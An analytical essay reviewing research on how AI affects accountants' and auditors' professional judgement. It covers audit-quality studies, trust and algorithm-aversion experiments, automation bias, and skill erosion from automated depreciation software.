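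The two studies disagree about staffing. Law and Shen argue that the earlier result is fragile because Big Four membership and firm size are so closely correlated that the estimate depends on how the analysis handles them. They also point out that slower job growth is not the same as fewer jobs. The dispute matters for judgement because a firm that uses AI to employ fewer juniors is using some of the saved hours to cut costs, and is training fewer future reviewers. Law and Shen found no evidence of lower total audit costs, and the 11 partners they interviewed said that fees had not fallen. These findings are compatible with auditors moving their time to riskier areas.

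The studies agree more closely on quality. Law and Shen found that clients of offices with AI staff had fewer serious restatements. Those offices also gave more accurate opinions on internal controls and on whether a company was a going concern, meaning able to stay in business. The going-concern result is the closest to a test of professional judgement, because auditors can't settle by calculation whether a struggling company will survive.

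Even so, a warning that counts as inaccurate can be good judgement. Errors occurred in 1.8% of the client-years in the sample, and Law and Shen classify most of them as Type 1. In audit research this usually means that the auditor warned that a company might fail and it survived. A company with an even chance of failing deserves a warning, whether or not it survives.

The proxy is also crude. Only 0.41% of employees in Law and Shen's sample were classed as AI staff, and an office counted as using AI after a single such hire. Larger offices and Big Four offices hired these people earlier. To reduce this problem, Law and Shen also used the local supply of AI talent to predict hiring, assuming that this supply affects audits only by making AI staff easier to recruit. The results held, but Fedyk and colleagues had found much weaker effects when they measured hiring by office instead of by firm.

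A newer study, *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, examines audit clients' use of AI, using data on US public companies from 2010 to 2022. Companies that used AI in their internal processes had lower audit fees and more disciplined reporting. Those that built AI into their products had more complex and riskier accounts, and their auditors responded with more scrutiny. Restatements became more likely at these companies but material misstatements did not, which the study interprets as better detection.

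Fedyk and colleagues treated fewer restatements as a sign of better auditing, but here more restatements are taken as a sign of the same thing. Both interpretations can be right, because a restatement happens only when there is an error and someone finds it. A low count alone could mean that an auditor prevented errors or missed them.

Clients' opinions are weak evidence that AI strengthens auditors' judgement. Half of the finance leaders in a survey covered by Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) said that AI had improved the quality of their latest audit. They can judge whether the auditors asked better questions, but they are poorly placed to know what the auditors missed.

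### A sparring partner in a mid-sized firm

*Shaping the Profession* (Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026), which the Scottish institute published in March 2026, looks more closely at people making decisions. The researchers spent a year examining generative AI at Beever and Struthers, a mid-tier UK firm that is now part of Menzies. They surveyed more than 200 accounting professionals, conducted 50 interviews and ran activities to develop staff skills. They also followed four people for six months, according to Herman's *AI in accountancy How to mitigate the risks*. The resulting case studies cover corporate finance research, benchmarking for internal audit, audit planning from board minutes, and extracting information from the UK companies register.

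ICAS reports that 74% of those surveyed said generative AI sped up their tasks, but only 22% said it had substantially increased their overall work rate. Checking may have taken up part of the time saved. Another possible reason is that the most common use, at 53%, was writing emails and editing text, and doing these faster does not save much of a working day. Both productivity figures are also self-reported, not timed. The 72% who feared errors must include many who found the tool useful.

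The strongest support for the optimistic case is that some staff used AI to organise information and explore alternative lines of reasoning. Leonid Sokolovskyy, one of the researchers, calls it an "interactive sparring partner" in Alliance Manchester Business School's *AI cannot replace human judgement in accounting, ICAS study shows*. For example, an auditor planning her work might read a year of board minutes, conclude that a lawsuit is the main risk, and then ask the tool to argue for a different one. If it points to a loan that falls due in March, she can return to the minutes and decide whether the point is a good one. She still does the reading and makes the decision, but she considers more possibilities.

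*Understanding the Impact of Generative AI on Professional Judgement* (Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 22 interviews, also describes two patterns of AI use that are harder to welcome than sparring. In one, feedback from AI becomes part of how accountants form their views. In the other, AI encroaches on the judgement itself. The paper treats judgement as something that develops through a person's interactions with the tool, rather than an ability the person already has in full. A workshop paper on the same fieldwork, *Understanding the Impact of Generative AI on Professional Judgement in Accounting* (2025), sorts these interactions by whether the knowledge involved is explicit or tacit, and whether the person uses the tool critically or merely as an instrument. On this account, the same tool could strengthen an auditor's judgement or replace it, depending on how she uses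 it each time.

Accountants may also be least likely to use AI as a sparring partner on the complex tasks where it would help most. Chai, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) reported preliminary findings in *Generative AI and Professional Judgement* that AI served as a sparring partner for structured and "less risky" tasks, while complex ones still relied largely on human expertise. Sokolovskyy later described AI as supporting every stage of the judgement process, so practice may have changed since then.

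To be a good sparring partner, AI has to disagree with the user, but Herman reports the ICAS team's warning that it can gradually learn a user's habits and biases and so narrow her perspective. The user also needs to know enough to challenge the AI. *Generative AI in Accounting and Auditing*, an early account of the project, reports that junior staff largely drove adoption at the firm, while senior professionals often saw AI as a risk. The most eager users were therefore often those least able to challenge it, much as in Choi and Xie's data.

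The study examines one firm closely, and the firm's own staff took part in the project. Its published findings describe how people worked and what they thought of the results, but do not compare the judgements people reached with and without AI.

### Better output and better judgement

Even a perfect experiment on output would leave a gap in the argument. Suppose that an AI tool classifies a share *a* of transactions correctly. The accountant who reviews them leaves a share *r* of the correct ones alone and fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones. Then

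accuracy of the pair = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Her judgement affects only *r* and *c*. Suppose she would get 85% of entries right by herself and the AI gets 95% right. If she approves everything, the pair scores 95%, ten points better than she would do alone, but her review has contributed nothing. If she fixes half of the AI's errors and never spoils a correct entry, the pair scores 97.5%.

Now suppose a new version of the software gets 98% right and she stops checking. The pair's score rises to 98%, so a firm that tracks only the output would record an improvement even though she no longer reviews the work.

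Most of the evidence for the optimistic case concerns the left-hand side of this equation. Choi and Xie's pilot found more accurate categorisation with AI, and the archival studies found better audits at firms that had hired AI staff. Neither result separates the tool's contribution from the person's. The confidence-score finding is more informative about *c*, since nobody can fix an error without intervening, but estimating *c* would require a count of right and wrong interventions.

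A supporter can fairly reply that clients want correct books and do not care who made them correct. This is a good answer for routine expense classification, where a firm might sensibly accept 98% accuracy with light review. It works less well for a loan-loss allowance. There is no known correct figure to check the tool against, so nobody knows *a*, and the tool may be wrong in the same direction on every bank it helps to audit. The reviewer matters most in an unusual year when the tool's assumptions stop holding.

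The time AI saves could improve an accountant's judgement if she spent it on difficult estimates and learned from them. The experienced accountants in Choi and Xie's study are the best evidence that people can work this way, but they gained most of their experience before generative AI existed.

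## Do accountants trust AI too much or too little?

Accountants say they are wary of AI. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgement. But opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. Junior staff in Choi and Xie's study accepted classifications that the software had marked as uncertain. Experiments are more informative because researchers can vary the source of the advice and its accuracy separately.

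### How much trust is right

The right amount of trust depends on how often the AI is right and how well the accountant would do without it. Suppose the AI's advice is right with probability *p*. An accountant accepts right advice at rate *a* and wrong advice at rate *b*. When she rejects advice, she reaches the correct decision herself at rate *r*. (The letters have different meanings here from those in the bookkeeping example.) Then

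accuracy = p × (a + (1 − a) × r) + (1 − p) × (1 − b) × r

The first part covers cases where the advice is right, and she either accepts it or rejects it and finds a correct answer on her own. The second covers cases where the advice is wrong, and she has to reject it and find a correct answer. The table sets *r* at 0.70 and compares three invented reviewers, first with an AI that is right 90% of the time and then with one that is right 60% of the time.

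| Reviewer | Accepts right advice (a) | Accepts wrong advice (b) | Accuracy if p = 0.90 | Accuracy if p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Discerning | 95% | 40% | 93% | 76% |
| Suspicious | 75% | 40% | 87% | 72% |

With the better AI, the trusting reviewer adds nothing, because the AI alone would also score 90%. The discerning reviewer adds three percentage points. The suspicious reviewer rejects just as many wrong answers, but she also rejects so many right ones that the AI would do better without her. Because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice here, a reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong advice must accept about 84% of the right advice to match the AI.

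With the weaker AI, the suspicious reviewer scores higher than the trusting one, who would do better working alone, where she scores 70%. A reviewer with the same habits can therefore trust AI too much in one year and too little in another. A credit model that did well in calm years could perform like the weaker AI in a downturn, and its output might look as orderly as before.

The formula makes two simplifications that matter for audit. It uses the same *r* for every case, although the loans that confuse the AI may also confuse the auditor. It also assumes that advice is either right or wrong, whereas an allowance can only fall inside or outside a defensible range. But it shows that trust has to be measured by two rates. Getting people to accept more AI advice helps only if *a* rises more than enough to offset any rise in *b*.

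### Auditors who discount sound evidence

The main accounting experiment on algorithm aversion uses a loan-loss allowance. In *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave Big Four audit seniors a case about a fictitious lender, Heartland National Bank. The 170 seniors in the working paper had about four years' experience on average.

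Heartland's allowance depended on the value of the property securing its loans, and many of the valuations were out of date. The audit firm used three indices of commercial property prices to update them. The bank's managers used only the two most aggressive, which gave higher property values and so a smaller allowance. Based on the audit firm's evidence, the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The managers were confident in their method and preferred not to change anything.

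Every senior read the same evidence from the audit firm, but some were told it came from the firm's human valuation specialists and others that it came from "Amadeus", the firm's AI system. The case described both as approved sources. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In the more structured version, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly, and in the less structured version, it relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts. The seniors then proposed an adjustment, with these average results.

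| Management's process | Evidence from human specialists | Same evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| More structured | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Less structured | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

The source made a significant difference only in the first row. Seniors thought better of management's evidence when the process was structured, whichever source their own firm had used, but only those with AI evidence made clearly smaller adjustments as a result. They gave way to the client when the AI disagreed with it and its process was structured, but they did not reject AI in general.

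An orderly process can still be biased. Commerford and colleagues point out that, in the structured version, swapping a single price index changes the estimate for every loan. Auditors who distrusted the AI were therefore less sceptical of management's flattering figure and accepted more of it.

The statistical support is moderate. The combined effect of source and structure was significant only after the researchers dropped 29 of the 199 participants for failing questions about what they had read. Only 4% of the seniors had worked with AI on an audit, so the results also reflect a profession to which such systems were new.

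A second experiment suggests why the source matters. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) gave 98 audit managers a case in which a client had set aside $28 million too little for insurance claims. The evidence again came from either human specialists or an AI system. Some managers received a memo that only outlined the method and assumptions, while others received a thorough explanation.

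With the brief memo, managers proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from AI than when it came from human specialists. With the detailed memo, they relied more on the AI and less on the specialists, so that they relied on the two about equally. Commerford and Holman explain this with a theory of persuasion in which people who cannot examine an argument rely on simple cues, such as who is making it. If they are right, some apparent distrust of AI is excessive trust in human specialists, because managers with the brief memo gave the specialists more credit than the full explanation supported.

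Auditors also trust some kinds of AI more than others. Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford asked experienced auditors to evaluate a patent valuation with help from an algorithm that either learned from new information or was static. Gies College of Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025) reports that auditors relied more on the learning algorithm when the valuation was highly uncertain, and that the difference was much smaller when uncertainty was low. A second experiment, with business graduates in the role of company managers, showed the same pattern. This is a little surprising, since an algorithm that keeps changing is harder for an auditor to re-perform and document. Ulla concludes that a firm's description of its system can significantly change how much staff rely on it. A firm could therefore increase reliance by describing its system better,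 without making it more accurate.

### Auditors who feel weak in digital skills

Peecher and colleagues trace some of the aversion to how auditors feel about themselves. Many experienced auditors built their careers on technical accounting and now hear their firms praise data analytics and AI. Those who feel weak in those skills may protect their self-regard by finding fault with advice based on data analytics or AI.

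The researchers tested this in two experiments with highly experienced auditors from firms in the Netherlands. They collected the answers in person, with pen and paper, to keep participants from being distracted (Moone, 2026, *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*). The auditors ranked their professional skills, mostly putting analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. They then wrote about either their strongest or their weakest skills.

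The next task was a seemingly unrelated audit case. A company's managers had chosen an aggressive discount rate (the rate that converts future cash into a value today), and a valuation specialist told the auditor so. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version of the case, but the specialist had relied heavily on AI in some versions and much less in others.

Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills gave the specialist's advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI, and they thought the specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice in this way. In the second experiment, they gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral third group, who had written about their commute to work.

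The result was the same kind of failure as at Heartland. Discounting the specialist's warning meant accepting more of the client's aggressive estimate, so defensiveness about AI weakened scepticism towards management. The working-paper version, *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025), calls the feeling of inadequacy behind this reaction "disaffirmation".

As a simple remedy, firms can ask auditors to reflect briefly on their professional strengths before they consider AI-supported advice. Peecher and colleagues present this exercise as a first step that does not replace training. Moone reports that the researchers also suggest calling AI training "skill building", because "upskilling" can imply that staff lack expertise now.

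I would hesitate to adopt the exercise on this evidence alone, because the specialist was right every time. The exercise raised *a* in the formula, but nobody knows what it does to *b*. A more secure auditor might judge each piece of advice on its merits, or she might become easier to persuade. The auditors also did the exercise immediately before the case, so the effect could be much weaker by the middle of a long audit.

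### Executives who accept the auditor's AI

Audit clients also have to decide what to do with AI-based evidence. Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie asked 115 financial executives to value a patent for a fictitious company. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) reports that 62% of the executives were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. They saw an initial valuation and a different one from the auditor, then decided how far to move towards the auditor's figure.

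The researchers varied whether the company used human valuation specialists or AI in its own reporting, and whether the auditor's estimate came from a person or the audit firm's AI system. When the company used only people, executives found the auditor's AI estimate about as reasonable as the human one. When the company used AI, they found the AI estimate more reasonable and ended up nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation if it came from AI rather than a person, a difference of $1,045,391 in the patent's value.

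Wisconsin School of Business concludes that financial managers trust AI, and most of all at companies that already use it. The study's design does not quite support the claim about companies that already use AI, because the executives read that a fictitious company used it, which is different from having worked with it for years. The result may show only that people find it hard to object to a method their own side has adopted. That could still matter in practice, since a finance director whose department uses AI to estimate its allowance would find it awkward to dismiss the auditor's AI.

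A patent has no single correct value, so a client's estimate does not necessarily improve when it moves closer to the auditor's. Companies normally have a strong motive to check an auditor's figure that they dislike, and these checks sometimes catch mistakes. If the auditor's AI is wrong, a client who accepts its figure willingly is less likely to catch the error.

### Auditors who ask too few questions

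In other experiments, auditors trusted technology too much. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, compared auditors relying on work by automated tools with auditors relying on the same work by a member of the audit team. Those relying on the tools were less sceptical. Peters argues that they used the tool's output instead of looking for information themselves.

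This seems to contradict Commerford and colleagues, who also kept the work the same and changed only the source. One difference is the kind of task. Tilburg University's *Audit quality can be improved by relatively minor interventions* describes the tasks in Peters's experiment as structured. People may reasonably expect software to be good at a procedure with fixed steps and be more doubtful of its estimates of property values. Peters also looked for reduced vigilance in later tasks and found no evidence of it, so the effect may be limited to the automated work.

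A tool's reputation alone can affect judgement. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors judged whether the fair value of a client's business unit was reasonable. The value supported the client's goodwill, the amount a company pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the case that implied the client's value was too high.

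The auditors read that the partner thought earlier audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough. They also read that their analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner wanted less scepticism, only auditors who had read that the tool was more sophisticated gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference.

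The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality influences opinions about others. It differs from ordinary automation bias because the auditors were not copying a wrong answer from the tool. They seem to have expected that a marketing claim that made the tool sound impressive would lead the partner to think better of a client-friendly conclusion that the evidence did not support.

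Auditors may also be less careful with analysis they did not build. In an experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby, auditors had either developed or inherited a data test that identified a warning sign of fraud (NC State University, 2025). The dissertation *The Human Factor in the Audit Technology Transformation* reports that inheriting a test weakens auditors' sense of ownership, and that they then take less sceptical action.

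The same dissertation finds that when auditors evaluate tests of a full population, such as every journal entry in a year, they tend to substitute an easier question for the one they should answer. For instance, an auditor might ask whether the software examined everything instead of whether its criteria could detect a fraud. This complicates the argument that wider coverage strengthens judgement.

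### Cognitive surrender

In 2026 psychologists published two sets of experiments on what people do when a chatbot is wrong. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles and answering trivia questions, so the results are not direct evidence about auditors. But the psychologists controlled whether the AI was right, which accounting researchers have rarely done.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the user's reasoning. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the user delegates one step but keeps control of the problem. Their three main experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball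 costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. They then followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, close to the rates for the trusting reviewer in the table.

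The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of the damage. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With access to the chatbot, they got 71.0% right when it was programmed to be correct and 31.5% when it was programmed to be wrong. Accuracy would average about 51% if the two cases were equally common, slightly better than working alone. Confidence rose more than accuracy, from 65% to 77%, and did not fall significantly as people met more wrong advice.

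The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle, which is relevant to auditors working to a deadline. Accuracy fell with and without AI, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

The third experiment is more encouraging. Some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, at 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more distrustful of the AI. In the formula, with *p* at 0.90 and *r* at 0.70, these changes would raise accuracy from about 88% to 91%, which is from just below the AI's own accuracy to just above it.

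Even so, people with money and feedback got only 45.5% right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve alone. Because they received both together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. The distinction matters because auditors have plenty of incentives but little quick feedback. An auditor who accepts a weak loan-loss allowance in March may not learn of the mistake for years, if ever. Managers could copy the third experiment only for work that can be marked straight away, although Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people.

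Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people choose to answer a question at all. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and used a language model that almost always answered the questions incorrectly.

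In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

The researchers then paid some participants $0.10 for each correct answer and took away $0.10 for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. These participants consulted the AI less often and got more answers right than other participants with AI, but they still rarely declined. In the experiment that reminded them of the money before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The pattern was much the same when the advice appeared without participants asking for it.

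An auditor can do something close to declining to answer by asking for more evidence, calling in a specialist or passing the question to her manager. A fluent draft answer could remove the feeling of not knowing that prompts her to do so. The analogy is limited because an auditor can inspect a loan file, whereas the film-quiz participants had little to go on apart from memory and the AI. They may also have had good reason to expect an AI to know more about films than they did.

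### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict comes from how researchers set up their experiments. Commerford, Peecher and their colleagues always gave auditors sound advice, so auditors could err only by giving it too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues almost always supplied wrong answers, so participants could err by believing the AI but hardly ever by doubting it. The first kind of experiment measures *a* and the second measures *b*, so both sets of results could be true of the same person. Shaw and Nave measured both rates, but in people solving puzzles.

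Auditors differ from the participants in these studies in ways that could push the results in either direction. They are trained in scepticism, but they also face pressure from clients, which participants in a film quiz do not. Their expertise should help them recognise wrong advice, but it may also give them a professional identity to defend, as it did in Peecher's experiments. The 79.8% from Shaw and Nave's puzzles is therefore not a reliable estimate for audit partners.

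The audit experiments also suggest that auditors trust technology more when its answer suits the client. At Heartland, seniors discounted the AI's evidence for an adjustment that management opposed. In the halo experiment, an impressive tool made auditors more lenient when the partner wanted leniency, but no tougher when the partner wanted toughness. This bias would be the most worrying explanation, because its errors would tend to leave profits too high rather than cancel out.

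The evidence for that explanation is still indirect. The halo experiment involved an analytics tool whose findings were not at issue, and no experiment described here gave the same auditors AI advice that sometimes favoured the client and sometimes went against it. The explanation also fits the financial executives' behaviour poorly, since they moved further towards the auditor's AI even though this meant changing their own company's figure.

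Most of the aversion experiments also depend on auditors knowing that the evidence came from AI, or from a specialist who relied on it. In practice, a manager may not know that a language model wrote half of a junior's memo, so she has no reason to discount it as AI work. Aversion may therefore protect against errors from a named system like Amadeus, at the risk of discounting its correct output, but not against errors in AI-written text that auditors don't recognise.

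Whether the AI advises or drafts also matters. An auditor who receives a second estimate can see that it differs from management's and has to choose between them. A draft contains hundreds of small claims, and she accepts each one unless something makes her stop. For a sentence she never checks, *b* is 100%. The experiment on inherited data tests suggests that she may also feel less responsible for following up on what the draft contains, although the inherited work there came from other people.

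Deloitte's consulting report for the Australian government, with its invented references, shows how such errors survive review. Fortune (2025) reports that the 237-page document also included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The government had already published it when Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media. The revised version discloses the use of a generative AI system. Reviewers could have caught these errors by looking up the references, without having to assess a difficult estimate. One case cannot show how often reviewers miss such errors, because the drafts they correct do not make the news.

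Experiments that deliberately give practising accountants wrong output from generative AI are hard to find. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments in which auditors either complete a loan-loss task themselves or prompt generative AI to do it. They predict that using the AI will lower auditors' motivation and harm their judgement on a later task, which would go beyond what Peters found for older tools. Because they intend to choose a task that the AI can complete suitably without human help, the experiments would test whether auditors think less carefully after using AI, but not how often they notice its mistakes.

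## Do accountants lose skills, or never learn them?

Experienced accountants can lose a skill once software does the work, and trainees may never learn it. The second problem is harder to see, because most trainees improve in their first years at work, even if they learn less than they would have without the software.

### Seven years of automatic depreciation

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of skill loss in accounting. It describes a Northern European accounting firm, called AccComp in the paper, with nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenues of about €130 million. One of the firm's units keeps the books for other companies, including energy companies with complicated accounts.

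Part of that work concerns fixed assets, the buildings, machines and vehicles that a company keeps for years. Accountants spread an asset's cost over its life as depreciation. In AccComp's country, depreciation in the accounts can differ from depreciation for tax, and someone has to track the gap. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and depreciates it by 10% of the cost each year in its accounts, but by 25% of the remaining value each year for tax. The charges are €10,000 and €25,000 in the first year, and €10,000 and €18,750 in the second, so the total gap grows from €15,000 to €23,750. If nobody records such gaps for several years, they can become large and hard to trace. The rules change often and give little practical guidance, so accountants learned this work mostly by doing it.

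In 2008 AccComp bought specialised software, which the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst calculated the rest, produced reports laid out like the official tax form, and supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. AccComp also took some precautions. The software could display the logic behind its calculations. The vendor offered training, and one accountant, the "key user", attended and passed on what they had learned.

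In 2015 senior managers replaced FAMSyst and the main accounting system with a single standard system that had no functions for fixed assets. They did not realise how heavily the staff depended on the old software. The accountants had to go back to Excel, and the key user, unhappy with the decision, left soon afterwards.

Some months later, the tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because FAMSyst had always done it automatically. One accountant, Amy (all names are pseudonyms), said the staff "didn't even know" that the software did this or that anyone had to do it. A reviewer who does not know that a step is required cannot catch its omission. AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor to trace the differences and produce correct tax reports. Another accountant said the firm would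 otherwise have faced sanctions.

The accountants asked for the automation back, but their managers thought the accountants, not a system, should hold the knowledge. Staff went through old client files in an offline copy of FAMSyst and extracted its spreadsheets to work out how it had reached its figures. They read the software manual and the tax rules, and consulted colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. AccComp later tried to automate some repetitive steps again, while keeping the know-how spread across the team.

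### From reliance to complacency

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with system dynamics, a method for mapping how causes feed back on one another. They start from the burden of the task, which accountants can lighten in two ways. They can work through it attentively until they become good at it, which takes a long time, or they can hand it to software, which helps at once. The two can coexist, but heavy reliance tends to produce complacency, and that sets off a loop in each accountant:

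more reliance → more complacency → less attention → less skill → a harder task → more reliance

The task feels easy as long as the software runs. What becomes harder is doing it without the software, so giving up the software becomes less and less attractive. A second loop runs through the firm:

more reliance → better results → a complacent firm → weaker upkeep of skills → less attention → less skill → more reliance

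AccComp encouraged most of its accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and it never assessed what they knew about fixed assets. Because work was going out faster and fewer errors were coming back, managers had no obvious business reason to be stricter about either.

The researchers divide "attention" into three parts, and the accountants let all of them slip.

| Part of the work | What it requires | What happened with FAMSyst |
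|---|---|---|
| Activity awareness | Carrying out or supervising each step and knowing what it does | Accountants rarely opened the function that explained the calculations |
| Competence maintenance | Keeping up with tax law and how to interpret it | They left the law to software updates, and Amy often tuned out in training |
| Output assessment | Checking that reports are right before filing them | They filed reports unexamined, and one pasted the software's answers into replies to the tax office |

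Nobody noticed the loss of skill because the software was right. People usually find out they are rusty by making a mistake, and these accountants had no occasion to make one. The tax office often queried their reports before 2008 but had few questions afterwards, which a manager could easily have taken for growing competence. The explanation function may have made matters worse, since accountants felt they could always look up the reasoning. The firm could also still get the knowledge from the vendor's updates and the key user, until it lost both. Sue, who had worked there for 15 years, told the researchers that there had been no danger because the software worked, which it did for seven years.

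### How far the case reaches

The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020, 13 of them at AccComp. They were studying automation in general and came across the lost skills by accident, so they did not choose the firm to fit a theory. But only four interviewees had experienced the loss first-hand, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested their skills in 2008 or in 2015. The researchers also derived the feedback loops from the same interviews the loops are meant to explain. Other accountants later found the model plausible and useful, which is a reason to test it but does not confirm it.

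The case also involves both lost skills and skills never learned. Sue had done the work by hand for years, but Amy and Mary, another of the accountants, joined the department around the time FAMSyst arrived and never came to know fixed assets as deeply as she did. Part of the team's problem in 2015 was therefore that some of its members had never fully learned the job, though it looked as if the team had forgotten it.

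The accountants' ignorance caused no known errors for seven years, until managers removed the software, so a firm that keeps its tool might never be harmed by the loss of skills. That argument holds only if the tool is almost always right. FAMSyst followed fixed rules, and its users had good grounds for trusting it. A language model may handle one asset correctly and the next one wrongly, so its reviewer needs the skill every week, not only when the firm changes supplier. It is hard to predict whether reviewers would keep the skill. Frequent errors might keep them alert, but a language model can also take over much more of the work than FAMSyst did.

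Doctors may be losing skills in a similar way. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a study of 1,443 colonoscopy patients in which doctors' detection rate for potential polyps fell from 28.4% to 22.4% once they no longer had the AI they were used to.

### What routine work teaches

In *Auditor judgment in the fourth industrial revolution*, Samiolo, Spence and Toh (2024) conclude that supposedly low-level audit work involves a good deal of deliberation and reflection, and that juniors may need this practice to become auditors. They draw on 44 in-depth interviews with auditors, regulators and providers of AI software. Audit firms usually automate the simplest work first because they assume it needs little judgement.

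For example, a junior matching 40 invoices to a client's ledger might find one dated two days after the year end and another from a supplier whose name differs slightly from the one in the ledger. She has to decide which to ask about, whom to ask, and whether the answer makes sense. If software matches the invoices and gives her a list of exceptions, she may still ask good questions about those, but she gets no practice in noticing what is odd. Citing the same research, Seethamraju and Hecimovic add that auditors need experience of low-value tasks to use AI well on high-value ones.

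Interviews are good evidence of what routine work involves but weaker evidence of what it teaches. A partner who spent three years ticking invoices has a strong motive to believe that the work made her a better auditor.

Carrasco (2016) tested the belief in a dissertation, *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*. Generative AI was not yet an issue, but audit firms were already moving basic work from juniors to service centres. The participants were accounting master's students with about seven weeks of audit experience on average. Some carried out audit tests on a company's investments, while others reviewed the same tests completed by someone else. They all then reviewed a different client's file, in which Carrasco had planted five mechanical errors, such as a missing cross-reference, and three conceptual ones, such as a bond in the wrong category. Some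 students worked alone, and others shared the room with a person playing an audit manager, who they knew would not review their work.

| Average mechanical errors found, out of five | Working alone | "Manager" in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Did the earlier tests themselves | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| Only reviewed the earlier tests | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Doing the work first helped students with mechanical errors, but only when the "manager" was there. It showed no gain on the conceptual errors, which are closer to professional judgement. This is some evidence against the view that ticking and matching builds judgement, but the experiment may have been too small and too hard to detect a gain. It analysed 67 students, who found about one of the eight errors on average, and a single session is a poor substitute for two years of practice with feedback. The effect of the "manager" also suggests that juniors depend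 on having senior people nearby, which they can lose through remote working as well as through AI.

Evidence from other fields is more worrying. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), a paper on generative AI in organisations, describes a 2024 study in which students who solved mathematics problems with a standard GPT-4 interface did worse on later exams without AI than students who had not used it. Accounting lacks a study like this, though the parallel is imperfect because a mathematics problem has a right answer, unlike a loan-loss allowance.

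*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports 13 interviews with interns and junior software developers. They decided whether to use AI mainly by asking whether they could check the result. This rule is sensible, but a beginner can apply it only to work she already understands. The paper argues that employers now want juniors who can evaluate code, while the shallow learning that AI encourages weakens that ability. An audit trainee hired to review AI output could be in the same position.

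### Whether juniors stop trying

AI could also affect learning by making juniors less motivated to think about work that software mostly does for them. The experimental evidence so far is mildly reassuring. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* (Pearson, 2025), accounting students stood in for inexperienced auditors and either did an audit task alone, shared it with a colleague or shared it with a technological tool. Those who shared it with a colleague were less engaged and performed significantly worse than the other two groups.

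Pearson measured how well the students worked, not how much they learned. The result may also depend on how much of the task is left for the person, because an auditor who only writes up a chatbot's conclusion has much less reason to concentrate than a student who still has half the job to do.

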